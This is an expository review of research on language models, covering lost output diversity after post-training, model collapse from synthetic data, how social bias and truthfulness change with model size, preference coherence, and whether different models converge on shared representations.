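The reasoning model learned from example answers from only two other models, so it had little variety to imitate. The ordinary assistant started from the fine-tuned reasoning model and regained some of the lost variety by training on examples from more sources. Preference optimisation then removed much of that variety.

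Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 70-billion-parameter models of Tulu 3, another open family. The diversity score for poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference optimisation.

The versions of Olmo 3 trained only by reinforcement learning kept most of the variety in their answers but were much less accurate, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the reasoning model.

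### How similar are different models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported 25 of the models in detail. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each model and converted the answers into vectors, which have a similarity close to 1 when the answers have similar meanings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

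For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much closer than that. They found that pairs of answers in the original data that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but it is smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

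Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The average similarity between answers from the same model was again about 0.8. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

Neither study compared the models with people, so it is unclear how much narrower models are than human writers on these requests. People, too, have called time a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers through a crowdsourcing site, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The comparisons between base and post-trained models are stronger evidence of narrowing, because the base model serves as a baseline.

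### Asking for several answers at once

A tuned model may still hold information about answers it rarely gives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have chosen evenly among options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. The models could describe the distribution correctly but couldn't follow it. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, also strongly favour certain options in random-choice tests. Nearly all of them kept choosing the same option in several tests that involved social identity.

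Zhang and colleagues use this ability to describe a distribution in a method called verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and a probability for each, for instance five jokes about coffee. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with this method, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a public training corpus. When they asked for one state at a time, it kept answering California and Texas. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for a single answer did.

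The probabilities in verbalized sampling may not matter much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers to simple questions when the prompt asked for all of them, allowing up to 100 answers, compared with 78% using the original verbalized sampling prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors just by rewording the request, for example asking the model to avoid clichés. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

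Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off the reasoning model's written reasoning didn't restore variety, and they conclude from this that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem alone. They didn't test prompts that ask for several answers, so their result doesn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues'.

### Errors, abuse and legitimate opinions

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. If 5% of replies on a forum are abusive, a model that matched the forum perfectly would be abusive 5% of the time. Wrong answers also add variety, so a model that stops making mistakes will give more uniform answers.

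Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers by measuring variety among the correct answers alone, on tasks with checkable answers. On one set of programming problems, narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety, and the removal of errors accounted for the rest. Narrowing accounted for 57–64% of the loss in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

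No such check exists for questions of value. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, the reasoning model's answers lost 78% of their variety in meaning. But they still often contradicted one another, and the measure doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared.

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily ask for another view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether tuning also makes it harder for users to get another view by asking. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one of two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side.

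The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became worse at choosing the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested value. Training them only to identify the matching answer restored much of this ability and left most of their default preference for the trained side in place. Commercial post-training is far less one-sided than this, so the experiment shows a risk but not how large it is in current assistants.

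### Matching a population's spread of views

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three goals for a model that serves people who disagree. Overton pluralism means that the model's answers cover the range of reasonable views. Steerable pluralism means that it takes the view of a specified group. Distributional pluralism means that it gives each view in proportion to the share of a population that holds it.

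Dierking and colleagues propose a way to reach the distributional goal without giving up preference optimisation. The developer sets a target share $\rho(s)$ for each stance $s$, and training maximises reward while keeping the model's stances close to those shares. If the model meets the target exactly, the optimum is:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\rho(s)\,\pi^*(y\mid x,s)$$

Here $s$ is the stance that answer $y$ takes. In the earlier example, a target of 60% for A and 40% for B would replace the split of 98% and 2%, while the reward would still favour the best answer within each stance. In the experiments, a language model judged each answer's stance. Training raised the reward on one value dimension and moved the spread of stances on another dimension closer to its target.

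Few other studies have tried to match a whole distribution of values, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). One method it describes uses a separate model for each community, such as Democrats and Republicans, and weights each model's answers by that community's share of the population. This works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) instead estimates a population's opinions from its demographic make-up, without training on survey answers.

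Even a model whose answers perfectly matched survey shares would have drawbacks. When people are split between two views, someone who asks the model once gets only one of them, chosen by chance, whereas an answer in the Overton style would explain both. Survey shares are also a poor target for factual questions, because the model would repeat a common mistake as often as people make it.

### What happens when models train on model-written text?

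People publish model-written text on the web, and developers generate it for training, so the training data for later models can become narrower too. When each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, the models can get progressively worse, which is called model collapse.

Rare items can disappear when models train on earlier models' output, even if each model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus exactly. Suppose one document in a corpus of 1,000 mentions a rare item. A model trained on this corpus writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 0.1% chance of mentioning the item, and these become the next corpus. The chance that none of them mentions it is $0.999^{1000}\approx37\%$, and once the item is gone, no later model can bring it back. The chance that it has vanished rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

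Shumailov and colleagues described this effect in a 2024 study. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each generation of models samples rare events less often and loses more of the long tail, until the models produce repetitive, high-probability text.

Tuned models should lose rare answers faster than untuned ones, because they favour common answers systematically as well as by chance. If each generation squares an answer's odds, as an exponent of 2 does in Zhang and colleagues' formula, an answer with a 10% share falls to 1.2% after one generation and 0.015% after two.

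These examples replace the whole corpus each time, which developers have no reason to do. If they keep the original 1,000 documents and add the new ones, the rare item stays in the corpus. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating data this way reduced collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable under full replacement in a simple statistical model, but argues that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome.

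The same review also says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone counts as collapse. Others require the loss of rare items or a change in how performance improves with more data. Adding human text to synthetic data can prevent the worst outcome but still leave a model worse than one trained on human text alone.

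Suppose each model squares the odds an answer has in its training corpus. If half of every new corpus is human text in which the answer has a 10% share, and the other half comes from the latest model, the answer's share of the corpus settles at about 5%. The human text keeps the answer from disappearing but doesn't restore its original share.

An average can also hide losses in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites proof that retaining real data can keep test error within a limit. But when Llama 3 was fine-tuned on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems in the paper's experiments, its strong skills improved and its weak ones got worse.

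The variety of machine-written training text matters as well as its quantity, and well-chosen text can improve a model. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each and trained smaller models on them. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered average accuracy on three tests from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on questions produced with a version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

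Keeping enough human text in the training data is hardest for languages that have little of it. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that generated text can more easily overwhelm a small body of real text, and that low-resource languages, dialects and marginalised viewpoints are already among the rare text that model collapse removes first. Collecting more human text in these languages is expensive, and the people who do it often receive little or no pay.

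## Do larger models become less biased?

Larger models recall rarer facts, but researchers disagree about whether they are also less biased. Bias grows with size on some tests, and on others it shrinks or follows no pattern. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers pose the test questions.

In theory, a larger model could be more or less biased than a smaller one. It can match the probabilities in its training data more closely, including subtle associations that a small model misses. For instance, a model that can't tell two dialects apart can't treat their speakers differently. But a larger model also follows instructions better, makes better use of the evidence in a prompt, and more often recognises questions that are likely to elicit a stereotype.

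Suppose a question gives no evidence about which of two people is bad at maths. Let $g$ be how often a model names one of them instead of declining to answer, and $s$ how often it picks the stereotyped person when it names someone. The share of stereotyped answers is $gs$. A small model with $g=0.8$ and $s=0.55$ gives 44% stereotyped answers, and a larger one with $g=0.1$ and $s=0.9$ gives 9%. If the test doesn't allow declining, $g$ is 1 for both, so the same models give 55% and 90%, and the larger one looks more biased.

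### Comparing groups or judging them one at a time

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested 19 open models on the same material in two formats. In the isolated format, a prompt mentions one group and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a school should hire Mary to teach maths. In the comparative format, the model must choose between Mary and James. The prompts never contain enough evidence for a right answer, and each comparison appears in both orders.

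Their measure, the parity gap, is how often a model favours one side minus how often it favours the other. A gap of 0 means equal treatment, and a gap of 1 or −1 means the model always favours the same side. To test the effect of size, they correlated the absolute gap with the number of parameters across 12 dense models from families with at least two sizes. The table gives the range of correlations across gender, race and religion.

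| Test | Comparative format | Isolated format |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (stereotyped sentences) | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| RedditBias (stereotypes from Reddit) | 0.49 to 0.71 | −0.05 to 0.47 |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who receives an advantage) | 0.69 to 0.84 | −0.37 to 0.04 |
| BBQ (questions without enough evidence) | 0.20 to 0.49 | −0.24 to 0.31 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity (who wrote a toxic remark) | 0.02 to 0.59 | −0.35 to 0.46 |

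Nine of the 15 correlations are statistically significant in the comparative format, but only one of 15 is in the isolated format. Each correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 12 models. A value of 0.69, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Models from the same family also aren't independent.

The absolute gap also doesn't show which group a model favours. On DiscrimEvalGen, which has the highest correlation for gender, the models generally favoured women. Larger models were therefore further from equal treatment, but not always in the direction of the traditional stereotype.

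The isolated format can hide a preference, because a model that would hire both Mary and James has a gap of zero even if it would choose one over the other for a single job. Most gaps in this format were close to zero, which left little variation for model size to explain.

Step-by-step reasoning may explain part of the link between model size and bias. The standard prompts asked for such reasoning, and Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at both memorising stereotypes and rationalising skewed choices. When the researchers asked for an immediate answer instead, the gaps in the comparative format were much smaller. For one model with 70 billion parameters, the gap on RedditBias fell from 0.82 to 0.05.

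### Countries, companies and politicians

Larger models showed stronger bias even in an audit that never asked them to compare names. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested 16 models, from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters, in English, Russian and Chinese. Each task used about 1,000 sentences with a blank for the name of a politician, country or company. Each sentence contained enough evidence to settle the right label, so any difference in a model's answers when the name changed came from the name. For example, if a country's funding claims turn out to be false when its partners check them, the label should be "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

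The average strength of bias was 0.105 in the larger models and 0.076 in the smaller ones, a fairly small effect. Its meaning depends on how Elbouanani and colleagues scaled the scores. For each name in each sentence, they calculated:

$$\delta=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $s$ is the model's predicted label, scored from unfavourable to favourable, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ over all the names in that sentence. They then averaged $\delta$ over the sentences. Doubling the influence of every name would also double $\sigma$ and leave $\delta$ unchanged. A higher average therefore means that the same names more consistently get favourable labels relative to the other names, not necessarily that names change the labels more. On this reading, the larger models were more consistent in which names they favoured.

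### When a low score comes from declining to answer

BBQ normally lets a model answer "unknown", which is correct only for its ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't identify the person. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) gave BBQ to ten models from three families. Accuracy rose with size in every family, from 49% to 89% for Qwen3 (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), from 39% to 92% for Gemma 3 (1 to 12 billion) and from 32% to 43% for SmolLM2 (135 million to 1.7 billion). They found no simple trend in bias. But most of their detailed bias figures compare compressed copies of a model with the original, so they give little idea of how much bias differed between sizes.

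The "unknown" option can make a model look less biased without changing its preferences. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions. Half the questions are ambiguous, and half have a clear answer that goes against the stereotype.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: stereotyped / other person / "unknown" | 60 / 20 / 20 | 6 / 2 / 92 |
| Clear: stereotyped / correct / "unknown" | 18 / 72 / 10 | 4 / 16 / 80 |
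| Stereotyped answers overall | 39% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 46% | 54% |

Model B gives far fewer stereotyped answers and is more accurate. But when either model names a person, it picks the stereotyped one on 75% of ambiguous questions and 20% of clear ones. Model B's score is lower only because it declines to answer more often. Declining is right for the ambiguous questions, but on the clear ones it means withholding an answer that the text supports.

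Something similar happened when Paxton and colleagues compressed the largest SmolLM2 model with one 8-bit method. The model gave biased answers 15.1 points less often, but it wrongly answered "unknown" 16.0 points more often, and its accuracy barely changed. In one question, a truck driver described as African pays with a food-assistance card and a Hispanic driver pays with an exclusive credit card. When asked who has the exclusive card, the original model wrongly chose the African driver, and the compressed one said the answer couldn't be determined. Of 26 compressed versions that gave fewer biased answers than the original, 20 also declined to answer more of the questions that had a clear answer.

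Giving models a neutral option had mixed effects on bias in the comparisons by Marcuzzi and colleagues. When they asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic remark, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters declined to choose 84% of the time. When it chose, its parity gap was 0.63, compared with 0.45 without the option. They call the option's overall effect marginal, but with the option, the gap among definite answers on BBQ fell by more than five points in nine of the ten models. Some models may therefore decline the questions on which their preferences are strongest.

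Low capability also distorts bias scores. The smallest SmolLM2 model's accuracy of 32% is about what random guessing among three options would give. A random guesser picks the stereotyped person no more often than the other person, so it has no skew, yet a third of its answers to ambiguous questions are stereotyped. As a model improves from that level, a score based on skew can rise while a score based on the number of stereotyped answers falls.

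This may help explain why *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts BBQ to Spanish and Catalan, found that bias scores generally increased with model size. In two families of base models, the larger version was also less accurate on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is to decline.

Removing the "unknown" option doesn't measure bias cleanly either. When Paxton and colleagues removed it from questions that models had declined to answer, larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tended to give more stereotyped answers to questions like "who is good at maths?" but more answers against the stereotype to questions like "who is bad at maths?". If the stereotype is that women are bad at maths, both answers name the man. A general tendency to name one group could produce this pattern without any belief about maths.

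### Trends that differ between model families

Whether bias rises or falls with size can also depend on the model family. *Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested image-reading models with generated portraits of students who differed in race, gender, health and social class. Bias in the Qwen3-VL family rose between 4 and 8 billion parameters, then fell at 32 billion. It fell steadily across three LLaVA models with 4, 7 and 13 billion parameters, but those models also differ in training, so size may not be the cause of the decline.

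*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic link between model size and endorsing such limitations in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, even though the Qwen models ranged from 8 to 235 billion parameters. But *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that larger models resisted cognitive biases better, with 56% of the improvement coming between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Many cognitive biases are errors of reasoning, so general capability should help more with them than with questions about what a society ought to permit.

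### Open and covert prejudice about dialect

An influential study of older models found bias changing in both directions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. In one version of the test, the tweets were paired by meaning. They compared how likely each model was to describe the writer as, for example, "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race, so a difference between the dialects showed covert prejudice. To measure overt prejudice, they asked the models about African Americans explicitly.

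Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English. They showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice, which would be expected if larger models are better both at learning associations with a dialect and at recognising questions about race. The trend is least certain for the largest of the four size classes, which contained only one model.

Training on human feedback mainly changed overt prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had this training. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for overt associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the average for covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. This fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that stereotypes persist after post-training. Covert prejudice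 also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models' verdict was guilty in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

Newer models also show covert prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they scored standard English as more articulate by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a moderate effect. When both tweets appeared in one prompt, DeepSeek-V3's effects were 52% larger on average. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found more bias when models compared groups than when they judged each group separately.

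When the models compared tweets side by side, telling them which dialect each tweet was in made DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model even more biased. When they rated tweets separately, the label made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama less biased. Kondapally and colleagues present the side-by-side result as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt prejudice is weaker than covert prejudice, but the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people and supplied no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues added a label to text already in the dialect.

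Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) report a small replication in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 15 matched pairs of sentences, one in African American English and one in standard English, and asked it to describe each writer with three adjectives from a list of six. It chose "lazy" for ten of the African American English versions and three of the standard ones. When asked whether the writer was a janitor or a software engineer, it chose janitor 14 times for the African American English versions and 8 times for the standard ones. Neither of these newer studies was designed to test the effect of model size, so they show that covert prejudice has persisted, but not whether it still increases with size.

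### Do larger models repeat more falsehoods?

Larger models seemed less truthful in early tests. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Popular myths appear often in web text, so a model that predicts web text better may also be more likely to repeat them. Abstention also contributed to this result, because the test counts "I have no comment" as truthful and the smaller models gave less informative answers.

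The pattern did not last. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 43.6% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without worked examples, compared with 29.5% for its earlier Gopher model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but had trained on more than four times as much text, so size was not the only influence. According to OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but post-training then produced a large gain. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on the answers, and a high score is now weak evidence of truthfulness.

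### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Size may also affect how consistent a model's preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper, that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, describe the method and test the claim. Mazeika's team asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a value $\mu$ and a noise level $\sigma$:

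$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preferences are coherent to the extent that one set of values predicts all the choices. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, and the noise levels are equal, it should prefer A to C about 85% of the time. Coherence increased with model size and persisted when the team reworded or translated the questions. Coherence doesn't imply fairness, because a model that always values lives in one country above lives in another is coherent.

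Trhlik and colleagues reply that these values depend on the task. They presented 50 outcomes to five models, either as a bare question or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks (average rank correlation 0.96), but the exchange rates between them changed much more. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89.

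In a separate test of preferences between countries, changing the task significantly affected 37% of comparisons for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Rewording the prompt affected 10%, and changing the sampling randomness affected 5%.

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to context. Across tasks, 33% of rank comparisons changed significantly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 12% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But the number of significant changes also rises when a model's answers contain less noise. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had more significant changes than the 8-billion one (17% against 12%), yet its outcomes moved by an average of 1.5 places, compared with 2.7 for the smaller model. Larger models could therefore be more coherent within each task without being more sensitive to a change of task.

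Most audits use the bare question, which also skews results. In the test of country preferences, all five models favoured richer Western countries more under the bare question than on average across the five tasks. An audit that uses only bare questions would therefore overstate how much these models favour such countries in other kinds of writing.

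## Do models trained on different data converge on one picture of the world?

If all models were approaching the same accurate picture of the world, the choice of training text would matter less as they improved. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose something close to this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that neural networks with different designs, data and training losses are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The claim covers both image-only and text-only networks. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Here the shadows are photographs and sentences.

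The convergence hypothesis is about models' internal representations, not their answers. A model turns each input into a vector, and the inner product of two vectors measures how similarly the model represents the two inputs. Two models have similar representations if the same pairs of inputs are similar in both, even if the vectors contain different numbers.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, each added task or piece of data rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must handle many tasks. Second, if a best representation exists, larger models should be able to get closer to it. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large models from learning needlessly complicated representations that no other model shares.

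They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and neither loses any information. The models train contrastively, learning to tell observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. With enough data, the inner product of a model's vectors for two observations equals their pointwise mutual information (which Yahia and colleagues calculated for pairs of words) plus a constant. If dogs and leads occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, so do their pictures and their names. A vision model and a language model therefore learn the same similarities.

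Real data doesn't meet these conditions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a description may not capture the experience of a solar eclipse. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) add that co-occurrence may differ between corpora. They also say it is unclear how far this result applies to language models, which aren't trained contrastively.

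### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues gave them the same $n$ items, such as pictures for a vision model and their captions for a language model. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ items that each model places nearest to it, $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of these neighbours that the models have in common:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

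Suppose the items are a cat, a tiger, a mouse and a piece of cheese, and $k$ is 1. The vision model places the cat nearest to the tiger, and the language model places it nearest to the mouse. If the two models agree on the nearest neighbour of each of the other three items, the score is 0.75. Two unrelated models would score 0.33 on average, because each item has only three possible neighbours. For $n$ items, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$.

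Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared ten neighbours for each, so the overlap expected by chance was about 1%. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of large differences.

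### How size inflates similarity

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with a model's width (the number of dimensions in its vectors) and depth (the number of layers), even when two models have nothing in common.

Width affects measures that compare all the similarities at once. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works much like a correlation between two models' tables of similarities and equals 1 if the tables match. When researchers pair each picture with a random caption, CKA doesn't fall to zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average value:

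$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{d_A\,d_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which each model's vectors spread. With 1,024 items, the chance score is 0.05 for two models with 50 effective dimensions each and 0.29 for two with 300 each. The chance level for shared neighbours doesn't depend on width.

Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match, so deeper models are more likely to match well by chance. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

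Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items of one model many times and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. The threshold $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and the corrected score is:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If a pair of models scores 0.44 and the threshold is 0.30, for example, the corrected score is 0.20.

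Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More able language models matched vision models more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on these neighbourhoods.

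### Larger test sets show less agreement

In a set of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The closest match to a photograph of a car could be the only other car in the set, and two models can then agree for lack of alternatives. In a larger set, the closest match might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption that names the same make for the language model, so the two could disagree.

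Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by increasing the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. The vision model and the language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in the smallest set but only 0.8% in the largest. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data still shared 35–62% in the larger sets, so the measure alone doesn't explain the fall.

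A score of 0.8% is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items. But Koepke and colleagues argue that beating chance doesn't show convergence, because identical representations would agree at every scale. When they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed stable as the set grew. The models seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. On this reading, Gröger and colleagues also compared fairly broad neighbourhoods, since ten items out of 1,024 is about 1%.

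Captions leave out much of what a picture contains, which might explain the disagreement between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues therefore had a Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gain stopped at 100–250 words. At that point, vision and language models agreed about the order of all distances 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other.

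The upward trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test on 55 language models, including recent ones. Models that did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, no longer matched vision models more closely. The trend partly held when they ranked the models by how well they predict text, so it depends on how model quality is measured. They also kept the vision model fixed in each comparison, and better vision models might raise the limit.

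### Shared neighbours without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues' comparison changed two things at once, because counting neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. This score also generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.97.

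They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree about its distance:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln D_A-\ln D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two models' distances, adjusted to a common scale. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. The table shows the weight for a distance that differs by 10% between the models, and how much of the original agreement remained on average.

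| Strictness $\tau$ | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 6% | 6% |

The last row sets an extreme standard, so its result doesn't mean that the models disagree almost totally. The first two rows suggest that the models typically differ by roughly 10–20% in how far apart they place shared neighbours. The stronger evidence against shared distances is that agreement rose less and less with model size as You and colleagues made the test stricter.

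Shi and colleagues explain the conflicting results by ordering the tests from strong to weak. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on neighbours and spanning trees. The reverse isn't true. Squaring every distance, for instance, leaves each item's neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA, so the same pair of models can pass a test of shared neighbours and fail a stricter one. In their account, the original hypothesis is that models agree on all distances, but its main evidence comes from shared neighbours, a much weaker test.

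However, stretching alone doesn't explain the difference between real vision and language models. Shi et al. fitted curves that could stretch one model's distances in any way that preserved their order, and these explained almost none of the mismatch left by a straight line. They also found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' spanning trees join an item to its nearest neighbour. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size has been established. You et al.'s evidence for global convergence therefore largely repeats the evidence from neighbours.

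Global convergence remains an open question, partly because correcting for depth can change the result. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, although with only three model sizes this could be chance. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

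Even the trend in shared neighbours can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing models. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the trend was 0.84 with that step and −0.92 with plain rescaling. This reversal concerns one family, but how the vectors are prepared has nothing to do with whether the models resemble reality.

### Why models might share neighbours

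Bangachev and colleagues propose an explanation for why models agree on neighbours but not on distances. They suggest that a model represents an item as a sum of vectors for its attributes, so that the vector for a tiger might combine "cat", "striped" and "wild":

$$f(X)=\sum_{i\in Z(X)}m_i\,a_i+\eta$$

$Z(X)$ is the item's set of attributes, which is the same for every model. The attribute vectors $a_i$, their weights $m_i$ and the noise $\eta$ differ between models. Two items that share many attributes are close together in any good model, but their exact distance depends on the weights.

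To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The rewritten vectors usually matched better across models than the originals, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's average vector also improved the match for every pair of models, as expected if part of the difference is a constant offset specific to each model.

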